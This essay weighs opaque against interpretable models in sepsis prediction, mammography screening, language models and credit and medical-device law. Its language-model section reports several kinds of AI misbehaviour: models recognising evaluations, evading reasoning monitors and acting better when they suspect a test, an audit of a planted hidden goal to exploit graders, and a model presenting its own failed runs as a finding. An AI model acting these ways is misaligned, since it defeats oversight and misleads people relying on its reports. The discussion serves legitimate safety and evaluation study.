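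Tarabichi later helped to test the second version. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems and found it more accurate than the first version at all four. False alarms remained common. Even with the threshold set high enough to miss 40% of cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged encounters involved sepsis. That threshold ranged from a score of 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get far too many alerts or far too few.

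The Tufts figures show how much the result can depend on what the evaluators count. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) first used the common method of keeping one score per stay. They kept the highest score from the eight hours before sepsis for patients who developed it, and the highest from the whole stay for everyone else. This method discards earlier false alarms for patients who later develop sepsis. Patients without sepsis also tend to go home sooner, which gives the model less time to flag them wrongly.

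The researchers then checked, for each hour, whether a high score was followed by sepsis within eight hours. This method gave 24 false alerts for each correct one, instead of 6. They also simulated muting, in which the software suppresses further alerts for eight hours after the first, and performance fell almost to the level of guessing. With muting, an early false alarm could block a later correct one. The four health systems got AUCs of 0.75 to 0.85 for individual predictions over a 12-hour window, perhaps partly because they, unlike Tufts, had adjusted the model to their own patients.

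Neither study of the second version measured whether it saves lives. External validation protects patients only if hospitals act on the results. Epic told researchers that 731 hospitals were using the second version by August 2025, and that more than 100 organisations were still using the first.

### The MASAI mammography trial

Opaque models have much better evidence behind them in breast cancer screening. In standard European screening, two radiologists read each mammogram. Sweden's MASAI trial tested whether software called Transpara could safely replace some of that work. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes Transpara as a convolutional neural network, a type of model commonly used for images, so it is opaque because it is complex.

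*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which, between April 2021 and December 2022, a computer randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites to AI-supported or standard screening. In the AI group, the Transpara software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, about a tenth of the total. The software also marked suspicious areas, but radiologists were told to look at the images before turning on the marks. They made the final decision whether to recall a woman for more tests.

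The trial's main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The table combines them with earlier figures from the trial.

| | AI-supported screening | Standard screening |
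|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled for tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity (recall) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

AI-supported screening found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms. The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower in the AI group, but this result is less certain, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers wanted to rule out an increase of more than 20%, and they did. They did not show that AI reduces interval cancers, although Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* is subtitled "Fewer missed cancer cases".

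The higher sensitivity may also overstate the benefit. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the extra cancers might otherwise have been found at the next screening round, and some might never have caused harm. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the lowest-grade cancers confined to the milk ducts, which is somewhat reassuring. The extra invasive cancers were mainly small and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Finding out whether fewer women die would take longer.

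MASAI is strong evidence for London's view. Without knowing how the network calculates its scores, the researchers showed that this way of screening works at least as well as the standard one. But at least one radiologist read every mammogram and could judge whether a marked area was suspicious. The trial therefore doesn't justify letting the network clear or recall women by itself. It also doesn't show that a readable model would have done worse, because neither group used one.

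### When a less accurate model might do more good

MASAI measured what happened when doctors used a model, and Hatherley and colleagues think the argument for accuracy goes wrong on this point. A diagnosis helps a patient only if someone acts on it correctly, and doctors may respond differently to a model they can understand. In an invented example, an opaque model flags 900 of 1,000 sick patients whom doctors would otherwise miss, and doctors act on 60% of these alerts. An interpretable model flags only 850, but doctors act on 70%. The opaque model leads to treatment for 540 patients and the interpretable one for 595.

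Hatherley and colleagues support this with research on algorithm aversion, in which people keep rejecting an algorithm's advice even after seeing it perform well. This aversion is most common among experts in the subject, people who have seen the algorithm make a mistake, and users who think it is opaque. The paper also cites a study in which some pathologists wanted software only to point out suspicious areas for them to judge themselves, and cared less about high accuracy. Hatherley and colleagues conclude that a blanket preference for accuracy over readability may itself be a "lethal prejudice".

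They also argue that designers have reason to build readable models even if doctors' preference for them is irrational, since a model that doctors refuse to use helps nobody. This is practical, but a hospital might also change doctors' minds with training or better evidence. Getting doctors to accept more of a model's outputs helps only if those outputs are right. In the experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, supposedly interpretable models could make people worse at noticing mistakes. If doctors in the invented example also accepted more of the readable model's false alarms, its advantage could disappear.

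London could accept much of this, because he too wants trials that measure patients' outcomes. The disagreement is mainly about what to do before such trials exist. London would start from the more accurate model and ask those who prefer a readable one to show that readability brings a benefit. Hatherley and colleagues think it is often uncertain in advance which model would help patients more. A trial that randomly assigns doctors to an opaque or a readable model would settle this for a particular decision. MASAI shows that specialists can use an opaque network productively, at least when they can check its suggestions against an image.

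### How models differ from drugs

A drug trial stays relevant for decades partly because the drug doesn't change. An aspirin tablet in Malmö has the same active ingredient as one in Cleveland. But software companies revise their models and sometimes replace them, as Epic did when it switched from a logistic regression to boosted trees. Hospitals can also adjust Epic's second version to their own records, so two hospitals that say they use it may be running different models. MASAI tested Transpara 1.7.0 on images from one manufacturer's machines. Its main result came almost five years after the first woman enrolled, and few companies would leave their software unchanged for that long.

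How a hospital uses a model can matter as much as which version it uses. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* compares three prospective studies. AI support increased cancer detection by 29% in MASAI and by about 14% in a Korean programme where one radiologist reads each mammogram. In the third study, replacing one of two radiologists with AI changed detection by only about 4%. The review gives a combined estimate but advises against using it because the studies addressed different questions. A hospital that wants to rely on one of these results should use the same procedure as the study, as well as the same software.

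A model's performance can also change as populations and medical practice change. Drugs work differently in different patients too, but a drug acts on the body, while a model uses records that depend on how a hospital tests and treats people. If a hospital begins ordering blood tests earlier, a sepsis model may perform differently even though the patients are no sicker. The model can also affect the data used to check it. Wong, Currey and colleagues counted a patient as septic only if doctors had ordered cultures and antibiotics. An alert might prompt a doctor to order both, which would make the alert more likely to be counted as correct. Wong, Currey and colleagues found that sepsis rates had not changed since the new model's introduction, which suggests that this effect was small at their hospitals.

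These problems make monitoring essential. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports encouraging results from routine use of AI. In a German study of 463,094 women, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without. In Denmark, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 while false positives fell from 2.39% to 1.63%. Neither comparison was randomized, so other differences between the groups could explain part of the improvement. Still, these results make it less likely that the benefit seen in MASAI depended on something specific to its four Swedish clinics.

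Even with plentiful test results, reliabilism faces the generality problem. Any output comes from many overlapping processes, and some may be more reliable than others. For example, a 75-year-old at Tufts gets a sepsis score from a model with an AUC of 0.86 for all hospital stays, but Tuttle and colleagues found an AUC of 0.75 for patients over 69. The AUC might be different again for 75-year-olds who have just had surgery. Evaluators can keep dividing patients into smaller groups, but they will soon have too few cases for a useful measurement.

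Knowing how a model works can help people choose the right group. A hospital that knows its model uses antibiotic orders can predict that the model may perform worse if doctors change when they order them. If the hospital knows only the model's past scores, it has to wait for performance to fall. Readability gives people a chance to anticipate such failures but doesn't prevent them, and even a simple logistic regression like Epic's first version can do badly in a new hospital.

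### What a person affected by a decision is owed

Good evidence that a model is reliable doesn't settle how people should act on its predictions. Durán and Jongsma accept that a justified belief in a model's output can't by itself justify a medical decision. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, also stress the difference between what we have reason to believe and what we have reason to do. A model might correctly predict that a patient has a small chance of surviving an operation, but whether to operate also depends on what the patient wants.

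Patients may have good reason to care more about accuracy than explanations, since they and their doctors usually want the same result. Hatherley and colleagues cite research in which members of citizens' juries were less likely to put interpretability ahead of accuracy in healthcare than in other areas. A borrower and a bank, or a prisoner and a parole board, are less likely to want the same result. The person being judged may need to know the reason for a decision to challenge it, whether or not the law requires one to be given.

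London thinks that limiting opaque systems to tasks for which they have passed rigorous tests would help protect people from arbitrary treatment. This rule would prevent many careless uses. But a trial measures how well a policy works on average, so even a successful trial of COMPAS would not have helped Glenn Rodríguez correct the wrong answer on his form.

Correcting the answer and rerunning the model would have helped him even if the formula had stayed secret. This would be less help to someone whose record is accurate but who thinks the model gives too much weight to an arrest at sixteen. To answer that complaint, the parole board would need to know how the model uses the arrest and explain why that use is fair.

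## Does the argument change for large language models?

A bank choosing a credit model can measure how much accuracy it would give up by using a readable model instead of an opaque one. Nobody can make that comparison for a large language model, the kind of network behind chatbots and coding assistants, because no scorecard or additive model can draft a contract or fix a computer program. A company that insists on a readable model has to do without these abilities. A company that wants them has to decide whether to rely only on tests of the model's behaviour or also ask for some inspection of its internal workings.

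This applies only to tasks that need a language model. If a bank used one to score loan applications, readable credit models would still be available, and the case for them would be as strong as before.

### Open-ended tasks and recognisable tests

A held-out score applies to a fixed population of cases, and evaluators of Epic's sepsis model can identify the relevant population. But people ask language models about tax, chemistry and marriage, and the mix of questions varies by user, so there is no single average error to estimate. A hospital can run a trial of one task, such as summarising discharge notes, but the result would not show how well the model performs other tasks.

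Sometimes people can check each output instead of relying on a model's accuracy score. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) mentions a proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. The proof is in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. If a proof passes this check, people can accept it without knowing how often the model is right. Few other outputs are so easy to verify. To find out whether a summary of a patient's notes leaves out an allergy, someone has to read the notes, which the summary was supposed to make unnecessary.

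A language model may also behave differently when its input looks like a test. If it behaves better in tests than in use, running more tests of the same kind won't reveal the difference. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its new model GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra. Such signs make good behaviour in tests weaker evidence of good behaviour in use, though they don't prove that the model behaves worse outside tests.

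Many language models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and developers monitor this text for signs of problems. But like an explanation from LIME or SHAP, the text is an output that may not match the process that produced the answer. OpenAI also found that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor at evading this kind of monitoring in some tests.

### High scores and inconsistent answers

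A model can score high and still be unreliable, even if it behaves the same way in tests as it does elsewhere. Kelly and colleagues at Google wrote 544 questions that most people find easy, grouped in families of four close variants. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right across repeated tries and all the variants in a family.

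Some simple arithmetic shows why the two figures can differ. Suppose a model answers question $i$ correctly with probability $p_i$ on each try, and the tries are independent. Over $n$ questions,

$$\text{single-try score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i p_i, \qquad \text{right on all } k \text{ tries} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i p_i^{\,k}$$

Two invented models with the same single-try score can then differ a good deal in consistency.

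| | Always fails the same 3% of questions | Has a 3% chance of failing on any question |
|---|---|---|
| Right on a single try | 97% | 97% |
| Right at least once in four tries | 97% | Over 99.9% |
| Right on all four tries | 97% | 89% |

A company could work around the first model's failures once it knew which questions caused them, but the second model could fail on any question, including one it answered correctly the day before. The five best real models were more like the second. They scored 100% when one success in several tries was enough, so their failures came mostly from inconsistency rather than a lack of ability. Among all 18 models, the gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding every time ranged from about 8 to 80 percentage points.

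These figures overstate how often models fail on easy questions in general. The exam included a family of questions only if at least one of five models got its first question wrong at least once in four tries. Also, 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, and letting the models reason for longer helped much less with these than with text. A company that uses a model only on text might see fewer errors, but it would have to measure that on its own tasks.

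The research group Epoch AI found a different kind of gap when it graded six models on its own employees' work, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), none of the models met the standard that Epoch expects of its staff. That includes Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which roughly tie at the top of Epoch's index of results from many benchmarks.

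*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round in which the two leading models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met an average of 65% of the items on a checklist. A manager would still have rejected or sent back the work on every task if an employee had submitted it. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their limit on output length too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about what the models could do. That mistake is worse than an obvious failure, because a reader who saw only the report might believe it.

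Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task from Epoch's benchmark because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Dropping tasks that models have mastered lowers their average scores and makes them look less useful than they are. The benchmark also reflects one organisation's work, and a law firm or a hospital might rank the same models differently.

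Both studies are good reasons not to choose a language model by one headline score, but they aren't evidence for looking inside the model, because the researchers found these problems by testing behaviour more carefully. Justifying inspection would require problems that better tests would miss.

### How researchers look inside a language model

When a language model processes a sentence, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. Researchers inspect these because they change with the input, while the weights stay fixed. The simplest tool is a probe, a small classifier trained on the activations alone to predict a property of the sentence, such as whether it mentions a doctor. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain that information, but the network doesn't necessarily use it.

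A single activation seldom corresponds to one concept, so many researchers use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the activations as a combination of more recognisable parts. If $h$ is a list of $N$ activations, the autoencoder computes a longer list $z$ of $M$ numbers, most of them zero, and reconstructs the original from it:

$$h \approx \hat{h} = b + \sum_{j=1}^{M} z_j d_j, \qquad M > N$$

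Each $d_j$ is a fixed direction that the autoencoder learned, $z_j$ is how strongly that direction is present in this input, and $b$ is a constant. Training rewards an accurate reconstruction and penalises using many directions at once. Researchers call these directions features.

The work then goes roughly as follows.

1. Collect the passages for which a feature's $z_j$ is highest, and guess what they have in common.
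2. Change the feature while the model is running, by adding a multiple of $d_j$ to $h$ or by removing $z_j d_j$ from it.
3. Let the remaining layers finish the calculation, and see whether the output changes as the guess predicts.
4. Repeat this on different kinds of input, and check that unrelated behaviour stays the same.

The last step matters because an intervention can show that a feature affects the output without showing what it represents. Lee and colleagues illustrate this with a model that translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish, which requires choosing a masculine or feminine form for "doctor". Suppose that in the training data every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor, and that researchers find a neuron that makes the model choose the masculine form. Suppressing it would change the translation whether it represents "doctor" or "male", but the model is inferring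 sex from profession only if the neuron represents "doctor". The two interpretations imply different model behavior for people who don't fit the pattern in the data.

| Sentence about | If the neuron represents "doctor" | If the neuron represents "male" |
|---|---|---|
| A male doctor | Active | Active |
| A female doctor | Active | Inactive |
| A male nurse | Inactive | Active |
| A female nurse | Inactive | Inactive |

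This is the same difficulty as with the chest X-rays in which the view always matched the diagnosis. Looking inside the network doesn't remove it, because researchers still need inputs in which the association doesn't hold.

Real interventions are often less tidy. Lee and colleagues report that changing one feature may alter several behaviours, that the same change may work on one sentence and fail on a similar one, and that several features may appear to control the same behaviour. A feature for refusing requests, which researchers had identified in chat conversations, did not carry over to ordinary web text. Lee and colleagues also cite Paulo and Belrose, who found that autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features. An auditor's list of features may therefore depend partly on which autoencoder the auditor trained.

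### What inspection would have to deliver

Lee and colleagues think inspection could count as a form of evaluation if its claims were falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. An experiment could prove a falsifiable claim wrong, and developers need such claims to repair a known fault. A reproducible claim holds across repeated runs and new kinds of input, so researchers can use it to detect a faulty mechanism behind an answer that looks fine. A predictive claim specifies failures that nobody has yet observed. If features for profession and sex were entangled in the translation model, for example, researchers could predict errors in sentences about female doctors and write test sentences to check for them.

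The third use would be the most valuable for deciding whether to trust a model, but it is the least established. The translation case is hypothetical, and Lee and colleagues report that sparse autoencoders often fail to find misleading correlations when the data differ from their training data. None of the four common families of methods they rated met all three standards.

| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
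|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models, which predict named concepts first and base the answer on those | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention maps, which highlight the words a network weights most heavily | No | No | No |
| Probes | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

These ratings are judgements, and other specialists might change a few of them. But *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) also suggests that researchers often claim too much. It compares claims in interpretability papers with the kind of causal evidence behind them. About 54% of the claims went further than their evidence, or 47% in a more cautious count that excused some conventional phrasing. The study treated hedged claims, such as "may encode", as if they were unhedged, so these percentages reflect what a hasty reader might conclude better than what the researchers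 believed.

Inspection has had some successes. Lee and colleagues cite a concept bottleneck model for knee X-rays whose accuracy improved significantly when medical experts corrected its predicted concepts. Adjusting a language model's features related to regular expressions, which are patterns for searching text, also improved its results on coding tasks that involved them. In both cases, people knew in advance which concepts mattered.

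### Two audits

In September 2025, Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (a report on the model's testing and safety) included an audit that used these methods. Behavioural tests had shown less misconduct, such as deception, than in earlier models. But the model had sometimes remarked that a scenario looked like a test, so it may have been behaving well because it suspected it was being tested. Anthropic's researchers examined which internal features had strengthened during training and found that some represented fake or suspicious situations. When they suppressed such features, the model misbehaved more often in some of the tests. Anthropic still judged it better behaved overall than its predecessors.

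This inspection changed what the test results meant, which more tests of the same kind could not easily have done. But suppressing a few features doesn't make a test identical to ordinary use, so the audit could not show how often the model would misbehave in ordinary use, which is the most important number. The researchers might also have missed a harmful tendency that didn't correspond to any feature they could recognise.

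Earlier in 2025, Marks and colleagues tested whether auditors could find a hidden goal that the researchers had trained into a model, in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. The goal was to exploit flaws in the system that graded the model's answers during training. Four teams investigated the model without knowing the goal. Three found it, using a mixture of sparse autoencoders, behavioural tests and searches of the training data. The fourth team, which could only send the model questions and read its replies, did not. The result favours giving auditors more access, but it doesn't show how much the autoencoders contributed, because the successful teams also had the training data. The study also had only four teams, and the researchers had planted the goal themselves.

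### Is inspection worth the effort for safety?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a well-known case for more of this work in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He argues that people can neither confirm nor rule out dangerous tendencies such as deception unless they can see how a model reaches its outputs. He wants a method that, like a medical scan, would reveal a wide range of problems before release. He thought extremely capable systems might arrive as early as 2026 or 2027, and considered it unacceptable not to understand how they work. Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to detect most model problems reliably by 2027. Lee and colleagues' ratings, from May 2026, suggest that the methods were still far from that goal.

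Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, doubts that interpretability methods will reliably detect deception in AI models. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, an essay from May 2025, he argues that current methods leave too much of a network unexplained, so researchers who look for deception and find none may have missed it. Nanda doesn't think behavioural tests can be highly reliable for very capable models either, since a deceptive model might recognise them. He therefore recommends interpretability as one of several imperfect safeguards.

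How much a second safeguard adds depends on whether it fails in the same cases as the first. Suppose behavioural tests miss 20% of dangerous models and inspection misses 50%. If the misses are independent, 10% of dangerous models get past both. If inspection misses every model that the tests miss, 20% still get through. Independence is somewhat plausible, because a model that behaves well in a test might still have suspicious activations. Developers could lose this advantage by training a model until it passes inspection, just as a test set loses its value once the test cases influence training.

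Amodei and Nanda disagree about how reliable inspection can become, but neither view supports releasing a model on inspection alone. Christopher Potts, a linguist at Stanford, reaches a similar position while defending the field. Potts (2025), *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, is a response to people who think that neural networks are too complex to understand. He argues that networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, so they should be easier to study than living things, which biologists haven't given up on. This is a good reason to keep trying, but it is less reassuring to someone who must decide about a model this year, since biologists have needed centuries and doctors still can't explain how some of their drugs work.

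Potts also argues that studying networks has already improved them. In 2013, for example, researchers used an early method of explaining image networks to find a better network, and work on how language models copy earlier patterns in a text led to new designs. He counts informal analysis as interpretability too, as long as it examines how networks learn and behave. This research benefits developers, but improving a model does not by itself justify relying on it.

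On safety, Potts concedes that he has no success story. His example is a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that flattered users excessively. People noticed the problem from the model's behaviour, informal analysis found the causes, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the model's standing instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody caught the problem beforehand by studying the model's internals. Potts uses a narrower definition of interpretability here than in his argument about improvements, where the informal analysis of GPT-4o would have counted. The narrower definition is more useful for this question, since the dispute is about what researchers gain from examining activations. A month after he wrote, Anthropic published the Claude Sonnet 4.5 audit, which is at least a partial success of the kind he wanted.

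Potts says that if his own livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would spend heavily on teams of people and AI systems that try to make the model fail, and base his near-term judgement on their results. He would also invest in inspection for the long term, because he expects behavioural tests to break down as the stakes rise and the situations become more adversarial. This division of effort seems sensible given the evidence. Behavioural tests revealed the inconsistency in Google's exam, the errors in Epoch's tasks and the flattery in GPT-4o, while inspection has so far been most useful for questioning good results that tests alone could not settle.

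Most organisations that use a language model can't divide their effort this way. A hospital that pays for access over the internet can test the model's answers, but it doesn't have the weights or activations, so it depends on inspections by the developer or by outsiders the developer allows in. If it had the expertise, it could inspect a model whose developer publishes the weights. Otherwise it is in much the same position as the hospitals that bought Epic's first sepsis model. They had the company's own account of how well the model worked and could check only its outputs.

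## What must a deployer show under the law?

A bank that uses an opaque model may owe a regulator, a court or a rejected applicant more than excellent test results. The main rules in the European Union and the United States don't set a minimum F-score or AUC. They differ mostly in how much a bank must understand about its model and what it must tell its customers, and some of the European rules do not apply yet.

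A loan refusal illustrates most of them. Suppose a bank's boosted-tree model uses hundreds of inputs, and the bank refuses anyone whose predicted risk of default is above 20%. One applicant has missed payments and high debt, and the model gives her a risk of 40%. If the bank reruns the model with low debt and everything else unchanged, it gives 12%. With the same debt but no missed payments, it gives 8%. (These are the figures from the earlier SHAP example.)

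### The American duty to give reasons

Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a US lender that refuses an application must give the applicant specific reasons in writing or tell her how to get them. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the lender to give the principal reasons for the refusal. Telling the applicant that she fell short of the lender's qualifying score is not enough. A bank that knows only that its model's output was 40% and that the model is usually right therefore cannot give the reasons the law requires.

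Under the official interpretation of the regulation by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored, but the lender need not say how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, it can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". The CFPB also considers more than four reasons unlikely to help the applicant. So the bank could write "missed payments" and "amount of debt". The applicant could check whether those records were right, but she would not learn that improving either one would have got her the loan.

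In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the CFPB applied this duty to opaque models. It said that lenders may not use complex algorithms if doing so leaves them unable to give specific and accurate reasons, and that failing to understand one's own model is no defence. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists the circular among the documents it withdrew on 12 May 2025. According to a summary by the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, the CFPB withdrew 67 documents in total and did not question the content of any of them in its notice, *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025).

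The CFPB's current position is harder to establish. *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* (Liput, 2026), a column by the head of a mortgage risk-management company, reports that the bureau issued Circular 2026-03 in May 2026. The reported circular's number and message closely match those of the withdrawn one, so a lender should confirm that the new circular exists before relying on it. The bank's basic duty comes from the Act and Regulation B, so it is the same either way.

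The Legal 500's *Fair Lending Groups Challenge CFPB’s Regulation B Amendments* (2026) reports that, since 21 July 2026, Regulation B has also stated that the Act does not authorise disparate-impact claims. These are claims that a neutral-looking policy harms one group much more than another, even if nobody intended it. Two organisations sued in October to overturn the amendments. While the amendments remain in force, a bank has less legal reason under this Act to compare its model's results between groups, although that comparison can reveal unfairness that a list of reasons for one applicant would not.

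### The European right to an explanation

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. A bank, for example, may make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the customer's explicit consent. If the bank relies on the contract or on consent, it must let the customer put her case to a person and contest the decision. She can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

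The leading ruling on that phrase is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy. When she asked how it had reached that result, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". However, the score it sent her suggested that her credit was very good.

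An expert appointed by the Austrian court thought she should get the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and a list of other scores from the surrounding year so that she could check the calculation. The Court of Justice instead held that she had a right to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither sending a complex formula nor describing every step of the calculation meets this standard. A company must explain its model even if the model is complex.

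So using an interpretable model does not by itself satisfy the law. A bank that gave its customer a page of additive-model curves might fail to comply, because the explanation has to make sense to her and not just to an analyst. But the Court said the Austrian court could find it sufficient to tell a person how far a change in her data would have changed the result. A bank can work this out by rerunning an opaque model, as in the loan example.

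Companies can't refuse to answer just by calling the model a trade secret. They must give the information they claim is secret to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the customer may see. The Court of Justice held that Austria could not keep a law that generally denied access whenever it would reveal a business secret. Disclosure to the authority or court also partly addresses the Austrian court's worry that a company could give a false explanation, since someone who sees the real calculation can check the explanation against it.

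A bank can't necessarily avoid these duties by having an employee sign the refusal. In *SCHUFA Holding* (2023), the Court held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. The EU's new consumer credit directive, which member states were due to apply from 20 November 2026, goes further for the loans it covers. It gives borrowers a right to a clear explanation and a human review whenever their assessment involves automated processing of personal data, even if a person makes the final decision.

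### Whether post hoc explanations are enough

Neither European nor American rules give general approval to SHAP, LIME or similar methods. The CFPB came closest to addressing them in a footnote to its 2022 circular. It warned that these explanations only approximate a model and that lenders must be able to validate them, which may be impossible for less interpretable models. The bureau has since withdrawn the circular.

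Regulation B's official interpretation gives lenders a choice of methods for selecting reasons. A lender may compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for all applicants or for those who barely passed, or use another method that produces substantially similar results. A bank could argue that SHAP qualifies because it also starts from an average. But the interpretation is written for a scorecard on which every factor has its own points, and a boosted-tree model has no such points to compare.

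A SHAP value does not measure the effect of changing an input. A bank that assumed it did could tell the applicant that low debt would not have got her the loan, when the model would have approved her. That explanation would be false under the European standard. In the United States, the bank could still truthfully name debt as a factor, because it would not have to say how much difference debt made.

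Some versions of SHAP assign importance to inputs the model never uses. This is a danger for American lenders, because a letter naming such an input would not describe a factor the lender actually scored. A bank should at least check each proposed reason by changing the input and rerunning the model. Each check takes little computation, but with hundreds of inputs the bank still has to choose which changes to try.

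### What the AI Act will add

The EU's AI Act of 2024 places duties on providers and deployers of "high-risk" systems, which include those that assess people's creditworthiness. A provider develops a system, or has it developed, under its own name, and a deployer uses it. A bank that builds and uses its own credit model is both.

Article 13 requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must supply instructions that state the system's accuracy, the metrics used and the known circumstances that could affect performance. Where appropriate, the instructions must also cover performance for particular groups. An F-score could supply only part of this information. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness throughout the system's life but sets no numerical minimum.

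Article 14 requires human oversight by people who can understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it. They must also stay aware that people tend to rely too much on automated output. None of this clearly requires anyone to follow the calculation from input to output. A provider might satisfy the article with an opaque model, thorough tests and well-trained staff, though a regulator could decide that staff can't interpret a 40% risk estimate without knowing what produced it.

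These duties do not apply yet. They were due to begin for credit models in August 2026, but an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus, took effect on 27 July and postponed them. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for credit assessment and the other uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and 2 August 2028 for AI in medical devices and other regulated products. Systems already in use by the relevant date are covered only if their design later changes significantly, though those used by public authorities are treated separately. A bank that introduces an opaque model in November 2027 could therefore avoid these duties for years.

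Article 86 gives a person a right to an explanation from the deployer if a decision based on an Annex III system significantly affects her and she believes it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. Unlike the GDPR right, this right applies whether or not the decision was fully automated, but only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. Article 86 is outside the postponed part of the Act, which is the first three sections of Chapter III. But those sections contain the rules that determine which systems count as high-risk, so it is doubtful that a refused borrower could use Article 86 before December 2027.

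### What bank supervisors look for

American bank supervisors are concerned mainly with losses to the bank. The Federal Reserve and two other agencies issued *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* on 17 April 2026, replacing guidance from 2011. It is aimed mostly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Supervisors will not criticise a bank just for departing from it, but they can still act if poor management of a model leads to unsafe practices or a breach of the law.

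The guidance divides validation into an assessment of the model's design, a comparison of its outputs with real outcomes, and continued monitoring. A held-out score covers only a small part of this. For models whose theory is hard to evaluate, the agencies suggest that interpretability measures or benchmarking against other models may be more practical. A bank could thus support its use of boosted trees partly by comparing them with an explainable boosting machine, which often predicts loan defaults almost as well. Close results might also give the bank less reason to use the opaque model.

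A vendor that sells a model to a bank may withhold the code and data, but the Federal Reserve still considers it sound practice for the bank to understand the model's design, development data and performance. The Federal Reserve also warns that even an accurate model can carry high risk if a bank uses it for the wrong purpose, which was the danger in using the pneumonia model for triage.

The guidance does not cover generative AI, so it would offer little specific help to a bank that used a language model to assess borrowers. The OCC, a banking regulator that helped write the guidance, said the agencies planned to request information about banks' use of such systems. The OCC also rescinded its own 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models.

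### Medical devices and test evidence

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) relies more on performance evidence than credit regulators do, and it doesn't require anyone to be able to follow a network's calculations. Most AI devices reach the market through the 510(k) process, in which the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The evidence is often a test on stored images, which is much weaker than a randomised trial like MASAI. The highest-risk devices need premarket approval, for which the manufacturer must provide reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness, usually with clinical data. By 2025 the FDA had authorised more than 1,000 AI-enabled devices, many of them for reading medical images.

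Readability can determine whether the FDA reviews a program. Under a 2016 law, some software that advises health professionals is not a medical device if they can independently review the basis for its recommendations and need not rely primarily on those recommendations. The sleep apnea scorecard might qualify, since a doctor can see every point. Congress treats opacity in this area as a reason to review a product rather than forbid it. The exemption does not cover software that analyses medical images, even if its explanations are clear.

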